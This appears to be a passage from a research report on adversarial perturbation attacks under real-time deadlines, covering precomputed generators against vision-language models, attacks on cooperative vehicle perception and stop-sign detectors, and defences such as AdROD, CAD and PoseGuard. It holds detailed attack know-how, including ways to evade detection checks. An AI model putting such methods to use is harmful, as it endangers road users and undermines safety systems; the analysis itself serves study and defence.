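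The SPARK generator takes both images as input. It starts with random noise and passes it through the same network four times, refining the perturbation each time. Training rewards a good perturbation after every pass but does not account for any later search.

The table gives success rates after 300 steps, averaged over six victim models. An attempt counts as a success if a language model judges the descriptions of the perturbed and target images similar enough.

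| Attack | Random start | SPARK start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAttack-V2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 15.3 |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 11.4 |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 7.4 |

SPARK alone succeeded on 53.4% of image pairs, a higher rate than two of the three attacks reached after 300 steps from a random start. Some of the gain in the table therefore requires no search. Starting from SPARK's output, 300 steps of MPCAttack added only 6.5 percentage points, while PRAFAttack added 15.6.

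PRAFAttack reached 63.4% after 50 steps when it started from SPARK's output, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps when it started from noise. Running SPARK takes about as much computation as two PRAFAttack steps and replaces at least 250 of them.

An attacker with a tight deadline would still have little time to search. Shahgir and colleagues report computation in arithmetic operations, so the times here assume a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations a second. At that speed, SPARK would take about 7 ms, 50 search steps 190 ms and 300 steps 1.1 seconds. In 33 ms, an attacker could run either SPARK and then six steps, or eight steps from noise. With only six steps after it, SPARK would provide nearly all of the attack's strength.

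### More than a head start

SPARK appears to do more than move the search further along its usual path. If that were all it did, it would always save the number of steps a random-start search needs to reach 53.4%. For PRAFAttack, that number is below 300, since it reaches 61.6% by step 300. But 300 steps from SPARK's output achieved 69.0%, compared with 66.8% for 600 steps from a random start, so SPARK saved more than 300 steps.

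One possible reason is that a long search overfits the perturbation to the surrogate encoders. Shahgir and colleagues saw a similar effect in their generator. A version with a separate network for each of its four passes reached a lower loss on the surrogates than the version that reused one network, but had a lower success rate on the victim models, 50.8%.

The advantage shrinks as the search gets longer. For PRAFAttack, it fell from 7.4 points after 300 steps to 3.4 after 600. Across all three test sets, the gain in success rate after 600 steps was no longer statistically significant on two of the six victim models.

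A starting point's success rate on its own is also a poor guide to how much it helps. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs from a different source, SPARK alone succeeded on only 19.9% of pairs, while PRAFAttack starting from noise succeeded on 43.0%. Starting from SPARK's output raised PRAFAttack's success rate to 52.0%, a larger gain than on the familiar kinds of images. Evidently, a perturbation can move the features a long way towards the target without changing the victim's description, so the search only has to cover the remaining distance.

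Some changes to the task make a starting point much less effective. Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and then tried to adapt its output to 8/255. Halving the perturbation gave a success rate of 2.6%, clipping it to the smaller budget gave 3.8%, and clipping after every pass gave 5.3%. A generator trained for 8/255 reached 22.1%. Starting PRAFAttack from that generator's output raised its success rate after 300 steps from 22.5% to 25.4%, a much smaller gain than at 16/255.

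The starting point was less sensitive to a change in the search. When the search used five surrogate encoders instead of the three used in training, the starting point raised PRAFAttack's average success rate against three commercial models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) from 48.8% to 53.2%.

Training SPARK took as much computation as 230,000 PRAFAttack runs with three encoders. If the attacker replaces 300 random-start steps with 50 warm-start steps, the computation saved matches that used in training after about 280,000 images. With five encoders, each step takes much more computation, and Shahgir and colleagues estimate that the savings match the training computation after about 22,000 images. These totals matter more for protecting a large image collection, which is one use they propose, than for an attack with a deadline.

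Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, use a learned starting point to shorten the offline work. They train one universal perturbation for each target image, using fewer than 20 source images. They find the starting perturbation by meta-learning, training on many targets so that a new one needs only a few steps. They report that 50 steps from this start match or beat 300 steps without it. An attacker could switch to a new target sooner, but adding the finished perturbation to an input takes as long as before.

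### When the search adds little to the start

If the generator is already good, further search may add nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this on the five cooperative-perception systems that HetPoison attacks. They ran a 500-step search from HetPoison's output and compared it with their ordinary search, which uses one zero start and four random ones.

The table gives the resulting AP. The generator figures come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the averages given earlier. The last column, calculated for this report from the paper's timings, shows how many steps fit into 100 ms after subtracting the generator's 2 ms, the fixed search overhead, and the time the victim takes for fusion and detection.

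| Victim | Ordinary search | Generator alone | Search from generator's output | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.271 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 21 |
| STAMP | 0.133 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 17 |
| CodeFilling | 0.801 | 0.704 | 0.688 | 6 |
| GenComm | 0.369 | 0.738 | 0.347 | 2 |
| UniTrans | 0.064 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0 |

On HEAL and STAMP, starting from the generator's perturbation greatly improves the search, but 500 steps of search do not improve on that perturbation. AP ends 0.008 higher than with the generator alone. The gradient is zero almost everywhere in the attacker's message, and in this flat region the search keeps the generator's values. There, $g$ is zero and no number of steps could replace the start.

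On CodeFilling, the search improves slightly on the generator and reaches 0.688, almost the limit of 0.686 that the codebook sets for any attacker.

On GenComm, nearly all of the hybrid attack's effect comes from the 500 search steps. They lower AP from 0.738 to 0.347, but the ordinary search reaches 0.369 without the generator, so the generator's starting point contributes only 0.022. Both parts clearly help only on UniTrans, where the combination does better than either one alone.

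Wang and colleagues ran this test to find out why the ordinary search fell short, not to propose a faster attack. The 500 steps take 23 to 286 times the 100 ms deadline. Refinement helps most on the two systems that are slowest to search. After running the generator, an attacker would have time for two steps on GenComm and none on UniTrans.

Two steps would probably achieve little on GenComm, where five PGD steps from zero lowered AP only from 0.880 to 0.813. Large steps would also overwrite the generator's starting perturbation. Wang and colleagues' one-step search moves each value by 2.5 times its budget, and on GenComm and UniTrans the gradient reaches every value. As with Auto-PGD's first step, the starting perturbation would then affect the result only by influencing the step's direction. Smaller steps would preserve more of the starting perturbation but improve the attack less.

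On HEAL and STAMP, the attacker has time for about 20 steps, but even 500 brought no improvement. Within 100 ms, the attacker is therefore likely to do about as well with the generator alone as with additional steps on at least four of the five systems. On CodeFilling, additional steps could bring a small gain, at most 0.016 if six steps could achieve as much as 500.

### Reusing the previous frame's perturbation

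In video or a stream of sensor data, an attacker can continue the search from one frame to the next. Suppose each frame leaves time for one step, which adds $g$ to the loss, and the perturbation keeps a share $\rho$ of its effect when the attacker carries it over. After $n$ frames, it is worth

$$g\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}.$$

With one step per frame, if 90% of the effect survives each change of frame, the perturbation has the effect of 6.5 steps after ten frames and eventually approaches that of 10. If only half survives, it never exceeds the effect of two steps. The attack is also weak at first, because the first frame has had only one step, but starting from a perturbation computed offline can make up for this.

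*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) combines both ideas. The attacker controls one vehicle in a group that shares laser-scan features, and wants the receiving vehicle to detect a car that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The attacker prepares a three-dimensional object model offline. To add a car, the model can have the shape of a car. To hide one, a genetic algorithm deforms a box by repeatedly varying and combining candidate shapes and keeping the best. The resulting shape is universal, since the attacker can resize and turn it to fit different targets.

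For each frame, the attacker adds the prepared points to its own scan and uses the resulting change in the features as the starting point. It then takes one PGD step, limited to a small area around the target, and updates the perturbation carried over from earlier frames. If the target moves two cells across the feature grid, the attacker moves the whole perturbation by two cells. All of this uses the previous frame's data, so the perturbation is ready when the next frame arrives.

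The attack added a car in 90.0% of cases and removed one in 99.3%. Each goal was tested in 300 simulated scenarios of ten consecutive frames. The test for added cars was lenient, because any overlap between a detected box and the chosen place counted as a success.

### What each part contributes

When Zhang and colleagues limited an otherwise unrestricted search to one step, the attack's success rate fell by 63 percentage points for adding a car and 48 for removing one. Using the prepared object recovered 53 points for adding but only 8 for removing. Working one frame ahead did not lower the success rate.

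By these figures, reusing the perturbation from frame to frame matters most for removing a car. Even if the unrestricted search always succeeded, one step from the prepared start could have removed a car in at most 60% of cases. The finished attack succeeded in 99.3%, so reuse probably added at least 39 points. For adding a car, the same calculation gives a limit of 90%, which equals the finished attack's success rate.

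A car's shape is a very good starting point for an attacker who wants the detector to find a car that isn't there. Hiding a real car is harder to prepare for, because the other vehicles keep sending features that show it. This may be why hiding a car benefits more from further optimization steps than adding one does.

The PGD step took 67 ms on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, and adding the prepared points took less than 1 ms. The whole computation took 89 ms on average, which fit within the 100 ms between scans but left too little time for a second PGD step.

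Even the single step leaves little time for communication. Zhang and colleagues require the computation to finish within $T - 2t_T$, where $T$ is the time between scans and $t_T$ is the transmission delay, because data must reach the attacker and the altered features must reach the victim. With 89 ms of computing, each transmission may take at most 5.5 ms. Their defence needs about 10 ms to send a map of around 10 kilobytes, and a delay that long would leave the attacker only 80 ms of the 89 ms it needs. A faster card would solve the problem, as would aiming two frames ahead.

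The attack still works when some of its data is old. Giving each scan a 50% chance of a 100 ms delay had very little effect on success. Losing 10% of all messages lowered success by 10 to 20 points, about 10 of them because the attacker's own messages failed to arrive.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed data from three real vehicles at a test site. The attack placed a false obstacle in front of a turning car in 92% of frames in one scenario, and hid an approaching vehicle in 96% of frames in another. These are only two scenarios, but they show that the perturbation can remain effective despite the changes between real scans.

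Guo, Xie and colleagues (2020) apply the same principle to cameras in *SPARK*, which is unrelated to the 2026 generator of the same name. They attack visual trackers, programs that follow one object through a video. For each new frame, the attacker keeps the perturbations accumulated over earlier frames and searches only for a small addition to them. Guo and colleagues report that the search then converges within several iterations, much faster than when it starts from scratch.

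Starting from an earlier frame's perturbation suits tracking because a tracker typically searches a crop around the object's last position. The object stays near the centre of the crop, so the old perturbation remains roughly aligned with it. After a cut to another scene, the attacker would lose this alignment and have to start again.

### Saving queries

An attacker without the victim's gradients may need a good starting point even more, because a trial-and-error search can take thousands of queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2020) first run a gradient attack on local surrogate models. If the result doesn't fool the victim, they start a search from it that queries the victim. They also retrain the surrogates on the victim's answers, which should give better starting points for later inputs. AttackVLM, an earlier attack that Shahgir and colleagues describe, likewise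 starts a gradient-free search on a vision-language model from an image optimised on surrogates.

Fewer queries mean less waiting, but searching for a starting point on the surrogate model also adds to the run time if the search needs the current input. If each reply takes 50 ms, a 100 ms deadline allows at most two queries, and only if the starting point is ready immediately.

Suya and colleagues reduce the number of queries further by attacking the most promising inputs in a batch first. This helps an attacker who needs a few successes from a large collection. An attacker who has to alter a particular camera frame can't choose an easier one, so the low query counts for the best inputs are weak evidence that the attack would succeed within a deadline.

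### Choosing from a library

The attacker can also store several perturbations and pick one for each input, without any search afterwards. FastProtect (Ahn, Yoo and colleagues, 2025, *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models*) uses this approach to protect pictures from image generators that imitate a person or an artist's style. It trains the perturbations beforehand and chooses among them for each image, which greatly reduces the time needed to protect it.

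A small library of stored patterns can work where a single pattern fails. On the three-input classifier, an attacker who stores $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$ and its negative, and chooses between them by the victim's label, can achieve the same result as the generator in the earlier example.

How large the library can usefully be depends on how the attacker chooses a pattern from it. Trying ten patterns on the victim model takes ten forward passes, about as much computation as three to five PGD steps. A parallel processor may run the passes together, but an attacker with time for only three PGD steps might do better to run those instead. Choosing by a property of the input that is quick to compute, such as its class or its position in the frame, avoids most of that computation, but it works only if the property predicts which pattern will succeed.

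## Does run-time cost protect a time-constrained system?

A developer might accept that adversarial perturbations work in the laboratory and still consider a real-time system safe, because the attacker has too little time to compute one. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, make a brief version of this argument about attacks that evade a detector, which they say "may not be feasible in terms of computational complexity" in practical real-time systems. In full, the argument has four premises:

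1. A strong attack needs a search on each input.
2. The search takes longer than the deadline.
3. The attacker can't do the work beforehand.
4. The attacker's hardware is too limited to make up the difference.

If all four hold, the perturbation arrives too late. If one fails, the system may still be safe, but not because of run time.

### Does a strong attack need a search?

The time needed to compute a perturbation does not protect undefended image classifiers, because a single precomputed pattern from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues or their successors changes most of the classifiers' answers. The same is true of simple game-playing agents and voice-command systems. Computing time gives more protection when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, or when the system resembles GenComm, a cooperative-perception system. In simulations, only a long search did much damage to GenComm.

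Some attacks need no optimisation, so a deadline offers no protection against them. Sahu and colleagues tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which turn camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and braking. One attack blurred the camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves shaking the camera's stabiliser. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision or traffic violation. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 36 when the attack blurred every eleventh frame, 18 when it blurred every fourth and 0.13 when it blurred them all.

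These scores come from a single 1.1-kilometre route, and chance clearly affects them. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack but 100 in three of the nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. The collapse under constant blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller differences are unreliable.

### Is the search too slow?

A real-time system has to run its own model before the deadline, which limits how far behind a search can fall. A PGD step takes about two to three times as long as a forward pass. If the forward pass takes up a share $q$ of the deadline, an attacker with the same hardware and no other overhead can complete between

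$$\frac{1}{3q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2q}$$

steps, rounded down. For example, YOLO-small, a compact object detector, takes about 15 ms per image on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier. With a deadline of 100 ms, $q$ is 0.15 and the attacker has time for two or three steps. If the model took 50 ms, there would be time for one at most.

The time needed to compute a perturbation therefore protects large models that barely meet their own deadlines, such as UniTrans, but not small ones, such as the Atari agents. It also does not protect systems whose data arrive slowly, as in electricity forecasting. A developer who makes a model faster to meet a deadline usually makes the attacker's search faster too.

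Even where a few steps fit, they may not be enough for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer.

### Can the attacker work beforehand?

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) had already noted that precomputed patterns can fool models "on-the-fly" on images the attacker has never seen. It considered only universal patterns, but generators and perturbations carried over from earlier frames also let an attacker do work before the deadline. The time needed to compute perturbations therefore does not protect a system when the attacker has a good copy of the victim model and data similar to the model's inputs.

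The time needed to compute perturbations protects a system better when the attacker has only a poor copy of it. CodeFilling, for instance, was barely affected by perturbation generators trained on other systems. Fast-changing inputs such as speech also make attacks harder, unless the attacker can train a network to anticipate them.

An attacker can prepare in advance to evade a detector, which weakens the argument of Sahu and colleagues. An attacker who knows the detector can add its output to the generator's training loss. This makes training take longer, but a generator of the same size takes no longer to run. Their argument is stronger for sound waves and electromagnetic signals, because noise makes it difficult to deliver a precise pattern through the air, however quickly the attacker computes it.

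### Is the attacker's hardware limited?

An attacker limited to a car's existing computer may have little processing power to spare. But an attacker who owns the car can install a better computer, and HetPoison easily met its deadline on one made for vehicles.

This premise also weakens over time, because a camera's frame rate fixes the deadline for as long as the camera is in use, while the attacker can buy faster hardware. If a search takes 400 ms and the deadline is 100 ms, an attacker with hardware four times as fast can meet the deadline.

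### Do these attacks assume too much access?

The most successful attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim's parameters and can insert data into its input. But an attacker who can overwrite a camera stream could replay footage of an empty road and would not need a subtle perturbation. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on driving in which the attacker has no such access and can only put visible patterns in front of the camera.

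That restriction rules out many per-frame attacks, but it doesn't protect the system, because an attacker can compute a patch offline and print it. In an outdoor test, a printed patch on a stop sign defeated an undefended detector in every frame at 4 to 8 metres and in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 metres, but had no effect at 12 to 20 metres.

Cooperative-perception systems are even easier to attack when vehicles share finished detections, because the attacker can report a car that isn't there without computing any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that this succeeded in 98.7% of cases. Deleting a real car from the attacker's own report succeeded in only 0.3%, because the other vehicles still reported it.

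The main reply to the sceptic is that crude attacks are easy to notice. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack that scatters false objects around the scene, it created an average of 56 per frame, and their consistency check caught every attempt. In 2026, they showed that a subtler attack can escape such a check and still be dangerous. Their attack moves a car's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame, and in a driving simulator it caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs.

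The attacker also can't always replace the input. Someone playing sound into a room can add to a person's speech but can't remove it. In cooperative perception, an attacker who controls one vehicle can change only that vehicle's messages. The attacker needs a carefully computed perturbation because the false features have to outweigh the genuine ones when the receiving vehicle combines them.

White-box access is more plausible in this setting because every participating vehicle may need a copy of the model. The attacker's model doesn't always have to match the victim's. When the two vehicles ran different types of model, the 2026 attack moved the detected car close to the chosen position in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when they ran the same type. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the malicious vehicle is a legitimate participant.

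### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training adds no run time to the model, and it can make a short search for a perturbation much less effective. But on the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, long searches did little more damage than short ones, so a deadline would have added little protection.

The training also has to cover the right attacks. Wu and colleagues trained a detector on patched stop signs, which cut the success rate of three standard patches on stop-sign images from 70–85% to 15–19%. Patches still succeeded on 50–61% of images of cars, which the training hadn't covered, and worked about as well as before against people.

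Nor does resistance to a gradient step guarantee resistance to a precomputed pattern, as the hardened Pong agent showed.

### Changing the model at every frame

A defender can also make preparation harder by changing the model before the attacker can use what they prepared. AdROD, the defence from Wu and colleagues, creates several new object detectors for each frame by feeding fresh random noise to a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of other networks.

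Producing every weight would take too much memory, so AdROD adds a small correction to a fixed detector. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA,$$

where $B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the hypernetwork then has to produce 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. For YOLO-small, this reduces the size of the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

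The same noise also determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image. Each detector learns to detect objects in its own shuffled version, but the shuffling scrambles a patch designed for the normal image.

In one test, patches succeeded in 73% of frames against an ordinary detector. Changing only the weights lowered this to 61%, and shuffling the pixels without encouraging varied weights lowered it to 50%. Combining the two methods lowered it to 19.5%. Accepting every object that any of the ten detectors reported produced more false detections, so AdROD uses how much the detectors disagree to decide which uncertain objects to keep. This restored most of the lost accuracy, with a mean average precision of 0.541 on clean images, compared with 0.562 without the defence.

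An attacker who knows everything except the noise can design a patch to work on many possible detectors. When Wu and colleagues tried this, a patch designed against the original detector and two generated ones succeeded in 25.7% of frames. With ten generated detectors, the rate fell to 15.3%, although ten should represent the defence better than two.

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger set of detectors makes the patch harder to optimise. But the patch designed against ten detectors also succeeded in only 22% of frames against the undefended detector, compared with 73% for an ordinary patch, so the optimisation may have stopped too early. An attacker preparing a patch offline can run the optimisation for longer, and the results don't show how well AdROD would withstand that.

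They also don't test whether it protects against an online search, because the attacker in this study couldn't alter the camera stream. Fresh randomness alone isn't enough to stop such a search, as the long search against GenComm showed.

### The defence has a deadline too

Like an attack, a defence can be too slow to meet the deadline. ObjectSeeker, which runs the detector repeatedly with different parts of the image covered, took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector in tests by Wu and colleagues. If the undefended detector takes about 14 ms per frame, ObjectSeeker would take about 1.4 seconds.

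AdROD has an always-on version and an on-demand version. If the undefended detector takes $\lambda$ per frame and AdROD generates $K$ new detectors, the always-on version takes

$$\lambda(1.148K + 1.63).$$

With ten detectors, the defence processed 5.4 frames a second on the Jetson AGX Xavier, or one every 185 ms. The formula implies that only four detectors would fit into 100 ms. Attacks became less successful as the number of detectors rose to ten, so using fewer to meet the deadline would weaken the protection.

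The on-demand version normally runs only the original detector and a program that tracks the detected objects. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD starts generating detectors one at a time and stops once it finds the object again. Under attack, the on-demand version took an average of 72 ms per frame, which corresponds to about three extra detectors.

Wu and colleagues conclude that this meets a 100 ms deadline, but an average doesn't show that every frame will. A frame that needed all ten detectors would take about 186 ms, so a patch that hides an object from most of the generated detectors could also make the defence miss the deadline.

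Waiting for three missed frames also causes a delay, which is 0.6 seconds at five frames a second. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 7 metres in that time. In driving simulations at that speed, the on-demand version missed more stop signs when the frame rate dropped to between five and ten frames a second, while the always-on version missed none at any frame rate tested. The always-on version may therefore be safer here, even though it is slower and misses the 100 ms deadline.

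Both versions worked less well on recordings from a separate vehicle-security challenge, where the car travelled at 20 kilometres an hour. The two patches tested there succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames without a defence, and in 22% to 35% with AdROD.

### Removing universal patterns

A defender can take advantage of what universal patterns have in common. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that these patterns make a few neurons dominate the deeper layers of a network. They measured this with entropy. After converting a layer's outputs into positive shares $p_k$ that sum to 1, they computed

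$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

For example, four neurons with equal shares give an entropy of 1.386. If one neuron has a share of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, the entropy drops to 0.293.

The method creates images with low entropy and trains the network to classify them correctly, which teaches it to rely on more features. It needs at most 5% of the original training data and does not need any universal patterns. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. The method took an average of 19 minutes on an RTX 4090 and does not increase the network's processing time per input.

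An attacker can respond by computing a new pattern offline against the repaired network. This approach worked against the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained.

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* puts a correcting network in front of the classifier and checks what that network removes for signs of an attack. This leaves the classifier unchanged but adds work to every input.

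Such a check can be fast. The detector that Sahu and colleagues built takes 0.16 ms on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000. It compares overlapping views from three cameras, and the current frame with the previous one. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but its training data contained the same three types of attack as the test, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect new or adaptive attacks.

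### Comparing what the vehicles see

Cooperative perception gives the defender independent views of the same road. In CAD, the defence Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, each vehicle shares a map that marks places as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving vehicle first looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It then checks whether the detected objects fit the combined map. It raises an alarm if a car is reported in an empty part of the road or if no detection covers an obstacle.

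CAD can't check an area that no honest vehicle sees. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Attackers can still look for the gaps, as MVIG does.

The whole check took 92 ms, just within the 100 ms between laser scans. Old data affects the check more than it affects the attack. When Zhang and colleagues randomly delayed half of the scans by 100 ms, the share of false objects that CAD detected dropped from about 80% to 60%, even though CAD corrects for movement. Without that correction, the share was 35%.

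Slightly shifting a real car's apparent position is harder to detect than adding a fake car, because the false position overlaps the true one. PoseGuard, a defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, therefore compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect driving. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the whole feature map, but the change stands out in that small area. PoseGuard takes less than 5 ms.

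| Attack | Data | Detected by CAD | Detected by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering false objects | Simulated | 100% | – |
| Adding or hiding a car | Simulated | 81% to 84% | – |
| Moving a car by 0.5 to 2 m | Simulated | 47% to 73% | 96% to 99% |
| Moving a car by 0.5 to 2 m | Real | 21.5% | 80.5% |
| Moving a car by up to 0.5 m per frame | Simulated | 5% to 13% | 58% to 84% |
| Moving a car by up to 0.5 m per frame | Real | 5.5% to 6.5% | 49% to 53% |

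The abstract of the 2023 study reports a detection rate of 91.5% for CAD, which is higher than the study's detailed results for any of the attacks that add or hide a chosen car. The figures for attacks that move a car allow false alarms in 5% of clean cases. At that rate, a defence that checked one object per frame at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, so it would probably need further evidence before making the car brake.

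PoseGuard mainly detects the attacker multiplying the false features by two or three to outweigh the genuine ones. Without either this amplification or the neural-network correction, the simulated attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15%. An attacker can therefore skip both steps to save time and greatly reduce the risk of detection, though the attack will succeed less often.

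### Can computational hardness make a classifier robust?

Cryptography relies on problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether machine learning could be protected in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), written with Garg and Jha, they argued that it could.

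Run-time cost can protect a system even when a successful attack exists. Suppose a sensor attaches a 128-bit code to each measurement, computed from the measurement and a secret key. The classifier shares the key and rejects any measurement whose code doesn't match. An attacker who changes the measurement needs a new code. With unlimited time, the attacker could find it by guessing, but trying all $2^{128}$ possibilities at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

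In this example, harmful inputs exist but no realistic attacker can find them. The protection depends on a special input format and on the cryptographic assumption that the code is hard to forge. The classifier behind the check could be as fragile as any other.

Ordinary deployed networks have no comparable barrier. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute its gradients and use them to decide how to change the input. Most of this computation can also be done before the deadline applies, as with HetPoison. Theoretical hardness results usually concern how quickly the required computation grows with problem size, and they don't establish that a particular attack takes more than 100 ms.

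Adding codes to existing systems would stop only some attacks. A patch on a stop sign changes the scene before the camera records it, so the camera would attach a valid code to the altered image. A malicious vehicle could also attach a valid code to its own false data. An attacker can't know AdROD's random noise beforehand, just as they can't know a secret key, but they don't have to guess the noise exactly because a patch only has to work on enough of the detectors that the noise might produce.
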